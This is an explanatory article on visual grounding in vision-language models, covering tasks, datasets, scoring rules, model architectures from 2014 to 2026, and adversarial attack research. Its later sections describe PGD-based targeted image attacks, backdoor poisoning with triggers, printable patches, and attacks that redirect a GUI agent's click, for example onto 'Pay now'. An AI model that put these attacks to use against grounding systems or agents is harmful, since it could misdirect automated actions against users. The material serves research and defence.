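# Visual grounding with vision-language models: how it works and why its security has been little studied

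## What visual grounding is and how a prediction is scored

Visual grounding is the task of locating the region of an image that a natural-language query refers to. *GREx* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a photograph of four people, including a child in red and a child in white. A model receives the photograph and the phrase "The kid in red" and returns a location, usually as a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the child, written as four numbers. The location can also be a single point on the child or a mask of every pixel belonging to the child. An image classifier would return a label for the same photograph, and a captioning model would return a sentence. Unlike a label or a sentence, a location can be used directly by another program to crop the picture, click a button or steer a robot's gripper.

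Image coordinates start at the top left corner, with x growing to the right and y growing downwards. The four numbers can describe a box by its width and height plus either a corner or the centre, or by two opposite corners. Xiao, Yang and colleagues report in their survey *Towards Visual Grounding* (2024) that most models now output the two corners and divide each x by the image's width and each y by its height, so that every number lies between 0 and 1 at any resolution.

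### The tasks that share the name

The classic form is referring expression comprehension, in which a phrase describes exactly one object in an image and the model returns that object's box. The standard test sets are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) illustrates with phrases about giraffes. RefCOCO has short phrases such as "giraffe on left". RefCOCO+ forbids location words, so its phrases have to describe appearance, such as "giraffe with lowered head". RefCOCOg has longer descriptions. In all three, the image may contain several giraffes, and the phrase has to single one out.

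Phrase localisation instead starts from a whole caption, and the model returns a box for every noun phrase in it. For a caption like "a man throws a ball to a dog", it would return three boxes. *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) traces the task to a 2015 dataset, Flickr30k Entities. Unlike a referring expression, a caption like this isn't written to tell one man from another, so the task is difficult for different reasons. Xiao and colleagues observe that researchers tend to choose the task's name by dataset, writing "phrase grounding" when they test on Flickr30k Entities and "referring expression comprehension" when they test on RefCOCO, even when the model is doing the same thing.

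The classic task and its datasets assume that each query matches exactly one object. In generalised grounding, a query may match one object, several or none. In the photograph of the four people, "Everyone except the kid in white" has three correct boxes and "The kid in blue" has none. Ding and colleagues built the gRefCOCO dataset for this task, with 259,859 expressions, of which 90,064 have several targets and 34,537 have none. No-target expressions had to be plausible enough to mislead, so annotators could not write "airplane" for a photograph of children. Models trained only on the classic task tend to give a wrong box when nothing matches. This can happen without an attacker, and any system that acts on the box then receives a location even though the object is absent.

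Referring segmentation takes the same kind of query and returns a mask. Pointing returns one or more points, and its queries often name a function or a relation where a referring expression would name an object. For example, the benchmark *PointArena* (2025) includes "Point to the handle used for pouring". A point carries less information than a box, but *PointRL* (2026) notes that it can serve as a click, a target for a robot's hand, or the input to a separate segmentation model.

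GUI grounding is visual grounding on a screenshot, where the target is an interface element and the output is a place to click. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone screen with the instruction "View the new album of Jony J". The correct answer is "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning the point 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. The instruction states what the user wants, and the model must work out which element does it.

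"Grounding" also has a looser meaning, which often causes confusion. People call an answer grounded when it is faithful to the image, meaning that the model has not invented things the image does not contain, such as a dog. A vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and generates text) can be faithful without producing any coordinates. *Perceive, Ground, Reason, and Act* (2022) uses the term even more broadly, counting the matching of whole images to whole captions as visual grounding. Training a model to locate objects may not make it more faithful. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) cites work that found no causal link between grounding objectives and fewer hallucinated objects, although some researchers had earlier argued that there was one. An attack that makes a model describe things that are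 not there is therefore evidence about faithfulness, but little evidence about whether an attacker can move a box.

### Scoring a box and scoring a click

The standard measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. For a true box $A$ and a predicted box $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|}.$$

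Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. If the true box has corners (100, 100) and (300, 300) and the predicted box has corners (150, 150) and (350, 350), each is 200 pixels on a side and has an area of 40,000 square pixels. The overlap runs from the larger of the two left edges to the smaller of the two right edges, and from the larger of the two top edges to the smaller of the two bottom edges. This gives a square from (150, 150) to (300, 300), with an area of 22,500. The union is 40,000 + 40,000 − 22,500 = 57,500, so the IoU is 22,500 / 57,500, or about 0.39.

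By convention, a prediction counts as correct when its IoU is above 0.5, so this one fails. The score for a whole test set is the share of predictions that pass, which papers call accuracy, IoU@0.5 or Precision@0.5. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because shifting a 200-pixel square box off its target by 36 pixels both horizontally and vertically lowers the IoU to 0.51, and at 37 pixels the prediction fails. *A Better Loss for Visual-Textual Grounding* (2021) points out that boxes that don't overlap always score 0, however far apart they are.

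The usual test on screens is simpler. A click at $(x, y)$ is correct if it falls inside the true box, that is, if $x_1 \le x \le x_2$ and $y_1 \le y \le y_2$. When a model returns a box, Cheng and colleagues take its centre as the click. In the example, the centre of the predicted box, (250, 250), lies inside the true box, so the prediction passes the click test even though it failed the IoU test.

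Any predicted box that passes the IoU test also gives a correct click. If the centre of the predicted box lies outside the true box, at most half of the predicted box can overlap the true one. The union is at least as large as the whole predicted box, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.5. However, a box can fail the test and still give a correct click, as it does in the example for every diagonal shift from 37 to 100 pixels. An attack that looks successful on a box benchmark may therefore fail against an agent that clicks the centre.

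Accuracy under the click rule has risen quickly. In early 2024, *SeeClick* had the top score on its own benchmark, ScreenSpot, at 53.4%. By October 2026, the leading models scored 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, *Right Click, Wrong Box*, 2026). Harder tests have smaller targets. In *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), which covers professional software, the average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 3840 by 2160 pixel screen, a target filling 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels on a side. Errors also accumulate when a task takes many clicks. If each of $T$ independent steps has accuracy $p$, the chance of finishing without an error is $p^T$, a relation that *MedSPOT* (2026) uses in its tests on clinical software. At 95% per click, ten clicks in a row succeed about 60% of the time.

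The click rule can also be wrong, because a click outside the annotated box can still have the intended result. An online shop may link both a product's picture and its title to the same page, while the benchmark has a box around only one of them. Yuan and colleagues tested this by executing the clicks of three strong models in a browser and comparing the results with those of a click on the target. On a code-hosting site, about one in five of the clicks that the rule rejected had the intended result, and on an online shop about one in three did. Some boxes also contain pixels that do nothing when clicked, so the rule can accept a click that fails. For ScreenSpot-v2, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the rule undercounts correct clicks by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, which is about as large as the usual gap between a new model and the previous best.

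Masks and multiple targets need other measures. Referring segmentation uses the same overlap ratio, computed on pixels. The ratio is either averaged over images or pooled over the whole test set, which gives large objects more weight. For pointing, *PointArena* requires that the number of points equal the number of targets and that every target contain a point. For generalised grounding, Ding and colleagues give credit only when each true box has a matching prediction at an IoU of at least 0.5 and no prediction is left over. If "Everyone except the kid in white" refers to three people, two correct boxes score zero. A separate score, no-target accuracy, is the share of queries that match no object for which the model correctly returns no box.

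A correct box is also weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. *Revisiting Visual Grounding* (Conser et al., 2019) studied an older system that located the parts of a description, such as "A standing woman wearing dark sunglasses", in images and ranked the images by how well they matched it. A baseline that looked for the named objects but ignored the relationships between them ranked the images almost identically. Many photographs contained only one candidate for each noun, so the objects could be located without using the rest of the phrase.

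### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output, which in grounding means a wrong location. An untargeted attack on the photograph above succeeds if the box for "The kid in red" lands anywhere but on that child. A targeted attack must produce the location that the attacker chose, such as the child in white. The difference matters when an agent uses a screenshot to decide where to click, because a targeted attack can make it press "Pay now" rather than just miss the "Cancel" button.

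The perturbation budget is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, so a budget of 16/255 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The limit is meant to keep people from noticing the change, though it is only a rough measure of what they see.

To find a harmful change within the budget, most researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, credits to a paper by Madry and colleagues. It is a repeated search, and for a targeted attack it goes as follows:

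1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise.
2. Run the model and compute a loss, a number that is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's chosen output. For a model that writes coordinates as text, this can be the improbability of the chosen coordinates.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss.
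4. Move every value by one small step in the helpful direction.
5. Bring any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with original image $x$, step size $\alpha$, budget $\epsilon$, target $t$ and loss $L$, one round is

$$x^{i+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{i}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^i} L(x^{i},t)\big),$$

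where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. An untargeted attack moves the other way, and raises the loss on the correct answer. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran 100 rounds with a step of 1 and a budget of 16. A value can cross its whole permitted range in 32 such steps, so there is time to reverse early choices.

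Step 3 requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a very strong assumption and says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box setting, an attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most send it queries. Such an attacker can try a transfer attack, computing the altered image on a model whose weights are available and hoping it also works on another. White-box results do not show how often this succeeds for grounding, so it has to be tested separately. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, which makes it a fairer test of that defence.

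An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training. They alter some training examples to contain a trigger, such as a small sticker in the image or an odd word in the query, and pair each with a false location. The trained model grounds ordinary images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor, but when the trigger appears, the model returns the location the attacker chose. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, so altering 500 out of 50,000 gives a rate of 1%. NIST notes that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the later input, to set it off.

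The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, so it depends on how researchers define that goal. Suppose an attack shifts every box as in the worked example, to an IoU of 0.39. Its untargeted success rate is 100% by the IoU rule but 0% by the click rule. The rate also depends on which images researchers include, because a model makes mistakes on clean images too. If they count every wrong box as a success, they credit the attack with errors the model would have made anyway, unless they also report the clean score or exclude the images the model gets wrong without an attack.

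### A list of labels and a plane of places

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers and doesn't fully suit grounding. Unlike a grounding model, a classifier picks from a fixed list, often of 1,000 labels. An image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 24 billion possible boxes with whole-number edges. Even the coarse format of *SeeClick*, with two decimals for each coordinate, allows about 10,000 different clicks.

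An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. A box can be wrong by any amount, so whoever evaluates the attack must decide how far the box has to move, or how close it has to land to the attacker's chosen location, for the attack to count as a success. The number of possible boxes does not by itself make an attack easier or harder. Nearly all of them are wrong, which could help an untargeted attack, but many of the wrong ones are close enough to the object to be harmless in use.

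An ordinary classifier receives only an image, so an attacker can optimise against the exact input the model will receive. A grounding model also receives a phrase, which the attacker may not know in advance. An image altered to move the box for "The kid in red" may not move it for "the child wearing red", even though both phrases refer to the same child.

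## Detectors guided by text, 2014 to 2023

Before 2014, datasets of referring expressions mostly showed computer-generated objects, or small household items on a plain background. That year, *ReferItGame*, by Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, moved the task to ordinary photographs by collecting phrases through a two-player online game. The first player saw a photograph with one object outlined in red and typed a phrase for it, such as "man in red shirt on horse". The second player saw the phrase and the photograph without the outline, and clicked on the object they thought the phrase described. If the click was right, both players scored points and swapped roles. Only phrases that had led a player to the right object counted towards the dataset.

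The game produced 130,525 phrases for 96,654 objects in 19,894 photographs. A timer encouraged players to write quickly, and about half of the phrases named the object without giving its colour, size, position or any other attribute. The name alone was often enough to identify the object. Mao, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (2015) that some photographs contained only one object of a given kind, and that many labelled regions were background such as grass or sky.

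### Phrases that have to single something out

The RefCOCO family addressed both problems by using images from Microsoft's COCO collection, in which people had already outlined objects from 80 categories. For RefCOCOg, Mao and colleagues chose objects whose boxes filled at least 5% of the image and that appeared with one to three others of the same kind. One paid worker described each object, and another had to click on it using only the description. Up to three rounds of this process produced 104,560 phrases for 54,822 objects in 26,711 images.

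RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ came from the two-player game. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) reports 142,209 phrases for 50,000 objects in RefCOCO and 141,564 phrases for 49,856 objects in RefCOCO+, each in just under 20,000 images. For RefCOCO+, the game used a list of taboo words to enforce the ban on location words. The players were in a hurry and wrote about 3.6 words per phrase, while the RefCOCOg workers had no time limit and wrote 8.4. One goalkeeper is described as "Right dude" and "Orange shirt" in RefCOCO, and as "The goalie wearing an orange and black shirt" in RefCOCOg.

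RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ each have two test sets, testA for images with several people and testB for images with several objects of another kind. *Grounding Referring Expressions in Images by Variational Context* (2017) counts 95,010 phrases in RefCOCOg, which researchers split into training and test data in two ways. One split divides the objects rather than the images, so the same image can appear in both training and test data. RefCOCOg scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same split.

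*Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) added boxes to an existing set of 31,783 photographs, mostly of people and animals, with five captions each. Workers first decided which phrases in different captions referred to the same thing, then drew boxes for it, 275,775 in all. In a wedding photograph, "a couple" has two boxes, which are also the boxes for the bride and the groom. Words such as "outside" have none. Many phrases occur only once in the dataset, so a model cannot simply learn a separate detector for each.

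### Proposing regions and ranking them

The first neural systems worked in two stages. An object detector proposed candidate boxes without using the phrase, and a second model chose among them. Mao and colleagues built the second stage from a caption generator. Given a region $R$ of an image $I$, the generator assigns a probability to any phrase $S$, and the system picks the candidate for which the given phrase is most probable:

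$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{C}}\; p(S\mid R,I),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates. By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable region given the phrase, provided that people are equally likely to describe any of the candidates. A generator trained only to describe objects may find "the kid" a good phrase for both children in a photograph. Mao and colleagues therefore also penalised it in training whenever the phrase for one object was probable for another object in the same image.

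Phrases single out objects in different ways. A red ball among black ones is "the red ball", but among other red balls it may be "red ball on the right" or "red ball next to the cat". Yu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *MAttNet*, gave each kind of information its own score. For a candidate $o$ and phrase $r$, the total is

$$S(o\mid r)=w_{\text{subj}}S_{\text{subj}}+w_{\text{loc}}S_{\text{loc}}+w_{\text{rel}}S_{\text{rel}},$$

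where the three scores measure how well the object's appearance, its location and its relation to nearby objects fit the phrase. The model computes the weights from the phrase, so "red cat" gives most of the weight to appearance and "woman on left" gives more to location.

The detector limited both accuracy and speed. When Yu and colleagues supplied the true boxes of all objects as candidates, the model chose correctly for 84.6% of the phrases in testB. With boxes from a detector, accuracy fell to 69.3%, because the second stage cannot choose an object that the first has missed. The detector also took 0.31 of the 0.33 seconds needed for each image. Because the answer is always one of the proposed boxes, an attacker who wants to move it to an arbitrary place has to change the proposals as well as the ranking.

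### Predicting the box directly

One-stage systems dropped the separate proposals. *TransVG* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, FAOA, which turned the whole phrase into one vector and added it to the features inside a fast detector. FAOA still picked the best-scoring box from a list, but the list was now a dense grid of preset boxes and much longer.

TransVG predicts a box directly instead of choosing one from a list of candidates. It can output any box, but always outputs exactly one. It uses a transformer, a network in which every element of a sequence can draw information from every other. An image of 640 by 640 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 20 vectors, and the phrase becomes up to 40 more. The model adds one extra vector, which initially holds no information about the image or the phrase, and passes the whole sequence through six transformer layers. These layers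 add information from both to the extra vector, which a small network then converts into the four numbers that define the box.

Kamath, Singh and colleagues (2021) allowed for more than one box in *MDETR*. They started from DETR, a transformer detector with a fixed number of slots, each of which outputs either a box or "no object". MDETR adds the text to the input and predicts which words refer to each box. For a box around a cat, it would predict the words "a cat" in the caption.

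Trained on one short sentence per image, the model could learn to point to the main noun without using the image. Kamath and colleagues therefore joined several descriptions of the same photograph, such as "the person in the grey shirt" and "the other person wearing a blue sweater", so that the model had to tell the people apart. This produced 1.3 million text-image pairs from about 200,000 images.

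### Detection as matching regions to words

An ordinary detector computes a vector for each region and compares it with one learned vector per category. If the rows of $O$ are the region vectors and the rows of $W$ the category vectors, the scores are $S=OW^{\top}$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, which introduced the model GLIP, replaced $W$ with a matrix $P$ of word vectors that a language model computes from a prompt:

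$$S=OP^{\top}.$$

An open-vocabulary detector takes its categories as text at run time, so a user can look for different objects by typing different words. For the 80 COCO categories, the prompt is "person. bicycle. car." and so on. Li and colleagues converted an existing detector to take text prompts and found that its accuracy on COCO did not change.

A model of this form can learn from captions as well as detection labels, which gave GLIP's developers more training data. They trained a first model on 3 million human-annotated examples, used it to draw boxes for the noun phrases in 24 million captioned web images, and then trained a larger model on both sets. Without training on any COCO images, the larger model scored 49.8 on COCO in average precision, a measure out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. Faster R-CNN, a standard older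 detector, scored 40.2 after training on COCO.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, combined this matching with a DETR-like detector and brought the text in at more stages. For a photograph and a phrase, the model works as follows:

1. **Image features.** An image network turns the photograph into more than 10,000 vectors of 256 numbers each, which describe places in the image at several scales.
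2. **Text features.** The language model BERT turns the text into at most 256 vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. When the text is a list of categories, a mask keeps unrelated names from influencing each other.
3. **Cross-attention.** In six layers, the image vectors take in information from the words, and the words from the image.
4. **Selection.** The model multiplies every image vector by every word vector, notes each image vector's highest score with any word, and keeps the 900 best as starting points for boxes.
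5. **Refinement.** In six more layers, each of the 900 candidates draws on the other candidates, the image and the text, and adjusts its box.
6. **Scores.** The model multiplies each final candidate by each word vector. This gives a matrix with 900 rows and one column per word.

In the cross-attention step, the version in GLIP, on which Liu and colleagues drew, updates the image vectors roughly like this:

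$$O' = O+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(OW_q)(PW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)PW_v .$$

The $W$ matrices are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The fraction measures how relevant each word is to each place in the image, and the softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1. Each place then receives a weighted mix of the word vectors, so the features of a red jacket can already depend on whether the phrase contains "red".

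The score matrix is easiest to follow in a small example with invented numbers. Suppose the phrase is "kid in red" and only three candidates matter:

| Candidate box | "kid" | "red" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in red | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Child in white | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Adult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

For referring expression comprehension, Grounding DINO returns only the highest-scoring box, here the child in red. For detection, a user normally keeps every box that scores above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the box around the child in white would also pass because of its score for the word "kid".

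### The box loss

A good score is of little use if the box is in the wrong place, so training also has to correct the coordinates. IoU alone is a poor guide because it gives every box that misses the object the same 0. TransVG, MDETR and Grounding DINO all combine two other measures. The first is the absolute coordinate error, or L1 loss. For a predicted box $b=(x,y,w,h)$ and a true box $\hat b$, with position and size divided by the dimensions of the image, it is

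$$L_1=|x-\hat x|+|y-\hat y|+|w-\hat w|+|h-\hat h|.$$

TransVG uses a smoothed version. As Deng and colleagues note, this kind of error tends to be large for large boxes and small for small ones, even when the relative mistake is the same. The second measure, generalised IoU, doesn't depend on size. If $C$ is the smallest upright box that encloses both the predicted box $A$ and the true box $B$, then

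$$\mathrm{GIoU}=\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)-\frac{|C|-|A\cup B|}{|C|},\qquad L_{\text{GIoU}}=1-\mathrm{GIoU}.$$

The subtracted term is the share of the enclosing box that neither box covers. For two boxes 200 pixels on a side and level with each other, a gap of 100 pixels gives a GIoU of −0.2, and a gap of 400 pixels gives −0.5. The loss therefore falls as the boxes get closer, even when they don't overlap, so training can still move the predicted box in the right direction.

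Grounding DINO's box loss is $5L_1+2L_{\text{GIoU}}$. The two boxes in the earlier IoU example are each 200 pixels on a side and shifted by 50 pixels in both directions. In an image of 500 by 500 pixels, the coordinate error $L_1$ is 50/500 + 50/500 = 0.2. The enclosing box has an area of 62,500 square pixels and the union 57,500, so the GIoU is 0.39 − 0.08 = 0.31 and $L_{\text{GIoU}}$ is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The total loss is 5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.69, or about 2.4.

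Before computing this loss, the model matches each true object to one of its 900 candidates. It uses the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total mismatch, calculated from the same box errors and the word scores. An attacker who has the weights can reuse this loss with a false box in place of the true one.

### Accuracy from 2016 to 2021, and what was missing

These historical RefCOCO scores are the percentage of boxes with an IoU above 0.5. All four systems had to find the boxes themselves.

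| Year | Work | testA (people) | testB (other objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| 2018 | Yu and colleagues | 81.1 | 70.0 |
| 2021 | Deng and colleagues | 83.4 | 76.9 |
| 2021 | Kamath and colleagues | 89.6 | 81.4 |

Better use of language explains only part of the rise. The 2016 system had a detector trained on a small part of COCO. The two systems from 2021 use the same type of image network, and much of the difference between them probably comes from MDETR's extra training data. Some rival models from those years had an unfair advantage because their detector had trained on images from the test sets. Kamath and colleagues removed these images from their own data. On Flickr30k Entities, the share of phrases whose top-ranked box was correct rose from about 50% for Plummer and colleagues' improved baseline to about 84% for MDETR.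 Later models score close to the maximum on RefCOCO, whose labels contain errors.

Long queries remained difficult. TransVG cuts off anything after 38 words or word pieces, and on RefCOCOg, which has longer phrases, it scored 68.0%, barely above the 67.3% of MAttNet three years earlier. MDETR reached 80.9% with the same type of image network. In a study that Conser and colleagues cite, a system that predicted only the object's category, ignoring attributes and relationships, still did well on RefCOCOg. None of these models could work through an instruction such as "clean up old cookies from the Amazon store", where the model must work out which object on the screen serves the goal. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit give this instruction as an example of what people now ask of grounding models.

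Both design and training made it hard for detectors to handle phrases that match several objects or none. TransVG always returns exactly one box. MDETR and Grounding DINO can return many boxes, or indicate that nothing matches by scoring every box low, but the standard test gives credit for exactly one box per phrase.

### What text-guided detectors and segmenters do in 2026

These detectors remain useful when a short phrase is enough and a program needs every match. Liu and colleagues paired Grounding DINO with an image generator to let users replace an object by naming it, and *Grounding DINO 1.5* followed in 2024. In *Transformer-based Spatial Grounding*, Haq, Saqib and Zhang (2025) list satellite imagery among the main applications, with *RSVG* as a benchmark for it. Segmenters also help vision-language models that have no training in grounding. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit describe how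 a segmenter divides the image into regions and a program prints a number or letter on each, so the language model only has to name the right mark.

Meta's first Segment Anything model took a click or a box and returned a mask, and SAM 2 extended this to video. *SAM 3* (2025) also accepts short noun phrases as prompts, such as "yellow school bus". It returns a mask of every matching object and follows each one through a video. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that users now need different skills, because being good at placing clicks does not help with choosing words.

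SAM 3 also handles prompts for concepts that are not in the image. A separate part of the model, the presence head, predicts whether the concept appears, and the rest of the detector locates it. The training data covers 4 million different concepts and includes hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are plausible but missing from the image. Long instructions are still outside SAM 3's scope.

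*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) lists medical image analysis and autonomous driving among the applications of the Segment Anything family, so a wrong mask can have serious consequences. Researchers have also planted backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors. SAM 3's encoder computes the features of each image once, regardless of the phrase, and both the detector and the video tracker use them. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will type could therefore target those features instead of the answer to one phrase.

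## Attack research on classification, captioning and detection, 2013 to 2024

For most of the years when grounding was maturing, security researchers worked on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described altered images that a network misclassifies even though people cannot tell them from the originals. Such images seemed to exist near virtually every test image, which was hard to reconcile with the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The paper tentatively suggested that they are too improbable to turn up in a test set but lie close to every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

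Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the networks' linearity instead. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w\cdot x$, an attacker can change every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. The total change is

$$w\cdot\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)-w\cdot x=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the network's output. Real networks are only partly linear, but the argument led to a fast attack that computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget. Projected gradient descent, described earlier, repeats this in small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on images made with the fast attack, which reduced its error on handwritten digits.

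Attacks on classifiers were easy to compare because they all aimed at a wrong label and researchers could run them on the same public images. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) could already survey a wide body of work on why adversarial images exist, how to make them, how to defend against them and when they transfer. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, list the one-step attack, projected gradient descent and two refinements as the most common methods. They also point out that these methods require a classifier's label, which many tasks that combine images and language don't have.

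### Captions and answers

A search for early attacks on grounding will turn up *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which attacks a captioning model. Chen and colleagues use "visual language grounding" for a family of tasks that includes captioning, visual question answering, dialogue about images and generating images from captions. They don't list referring expressions as an example, although ReferItGame had come out three years earlier.

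Their white-box attack makes a captioning model, Show-and-Tell, produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. The model writes one word at a time, and at each position $t$ it gives every word $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_t^{(k)}$. For a target caption with words $S_t$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}=\sum_t\max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{k\neq S_t}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}.$$

The difference inside the braces is negative once the target word outscores every other word. When the target word's lead exceeds the margin $\kappa$, its position stops contributing to the gradient, so further updates are driven by the remaining positions. The attack minimises $c\cdot\mathrm{loss}+\|\delta\|_2^2$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image, with no fixed limit on the size of $\delta$. It searches for a value of $c$ that produces the target caption with little distortion.

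Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs from COCO. As targets they used captions the model had written for other photographs, to ensure it could produce them. The attack made the model produce the target caption word for word for 95.8% of the images. In one example, the model captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." A looser version, which only required up to three chosen keywords to appear somewhere in the caption, succeeded for 96 to 97.5%.

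They also tested whether ordinary classifier attacks would be enough to control the caption. Show-and-Tell contains an image network that can work as a classifier, and two standard attacks each made that network output the chosen label on all 800 test images. When the captioner received the same images, its caption contained the label, or a broader term such as "vegetable" for "broccoli", only 34.5% of the time for one attack and 22.4% for the other. An attack that controls the image network's label therefore doesn't reliably control the caption. The attack designed for the captioner nearly always worked, so these results don't show that captioners are safer than classifiers.

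Researchers continued to study attacks on captioning and question answering. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites a 2018 paper on attacking vision-and-language models, which has "localization" in its title, and a 2019 paper on attacking captioning. The 2018 title is misleading, much like Chen and colleagues' title, because the attack changed images to fool a question-answering model. Other attacks altered the question instead of the image.

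### Hiding and inventing objects

Object detectors return boxes, so attacks on them are the closest precedent for attacks on grounding. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort these attacks by aim in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. An attacker can make objects vanish by lowering the detector's score for whether a box contains an object, or invent objects by raising it. To change an object's label, the attacker minimises the detector's training loss, computed with a false label in place of the true one. Some attacks only slow the detector down, by creating so many false boxes that removing duplicates takes too long.

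Many of these attacks use a patch, a visible pattern that covers part of the scene and that someone could print and stick on a road sign or hold in front of their body. A patch has to work at different distances and angles and under different lighting. Attackers therefore optimise it over a random selection of such transformations $t$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(t(x+\delta))\big].$$

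Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the attack works. Nguyen and colleagues describe a patch, designed to hide people from a detector, whose loss has two further terms. One favours colours that a printer can reproduce, and the other favours smooth transitions, because a camera may not capture fine noise. Testing patches in the real world is expensive. One study of road signs simulated the stickers instead, but did not check how closely its simulated images resembled real ones.

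There are far more attacks on detectors than on grounding models, but Nguyen and colleagues still call research on detector attacks "relatively limited" compared with research on classifier attacks. Published results are hard to compare because studies use different detectors, datasets and measures, and many attacks have no public code. One earlier evaluation covered 13 attacks, only two of them designed for detectors.

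Even in attacks on object detection, the attacker rarely chooses a location. In the survey's terms, a targeted attack gives an object a label the attacker has chosen or makes the object disappear. Some attacks shrink boxes, and an untargeted attack may displace them. The survey has no separate category for moving one object's box onto another, although this would be the most useful attack against an agent that clicks on whatever it has located.

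### Grounding as a side test

Grounding appeared in attack papers from 2022 onwards, usually as one of several tests of a general-purpose model. ALBEF, a common target, was trained on pairs of images and texts to judge whether the two match, and it does not predict boxes. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) explains that ALBEF traces its matching score back to the image to get a heat map of the parts that contributed most, then uses the map to rank boxes that a detector has already supplied.

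Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF by pushing its internal representation of the image and phrase away from the original. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, reused images they had made to disrupt image-text retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. *VLATTACK* (2023) targeted UniTAB and OFA, which write a box as four location tokens. All three report results on RefCOCO+:

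| Attack | Model | Pixel budget | Result on RefCOCO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, image and one word | ALBEF | 2/255 | Success rate 19.2% (validation), 22.3% (testA), 14.0% (testB) |
| Lu and colleagues, image only | ALBEF | 2/255 | Accuracy falls from 58.5 to 53.6% (validation), 65.9 to 61.2% (testA), 46.3 to 43.7% (testB) |
| *VLATTACK*, image and at most one word | UniTAB | 4/255 | Success rate 93.4% |
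| *VLATTACK*, image and at most one word | OFA | 4/255 | Success rate 58.1% |

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the reassuring ALBEF results. The same type of attack from Zhang and colleagues succeeded 52.7% of the time when ALBEF had to judge whether a text followed from an image, and 65.7% when it had to find the caption for an image. The fixed list of boxes probably protects the model partly in grounding, since a small change in the heat map may leave the same box ranked first. Zhang and colleagues also report no grounding scores for their main contribution, Co-Attack, a stronger method that coordinates the changes to image and text. They only show heat maps in which the model's focus moves away from the object. Lu and colleagues tested Co-Attack on grounding and found it slightly weaker than their own attack, but they again used adversarial images made for retrieval.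 An attack designed for grounding might do much more damage.
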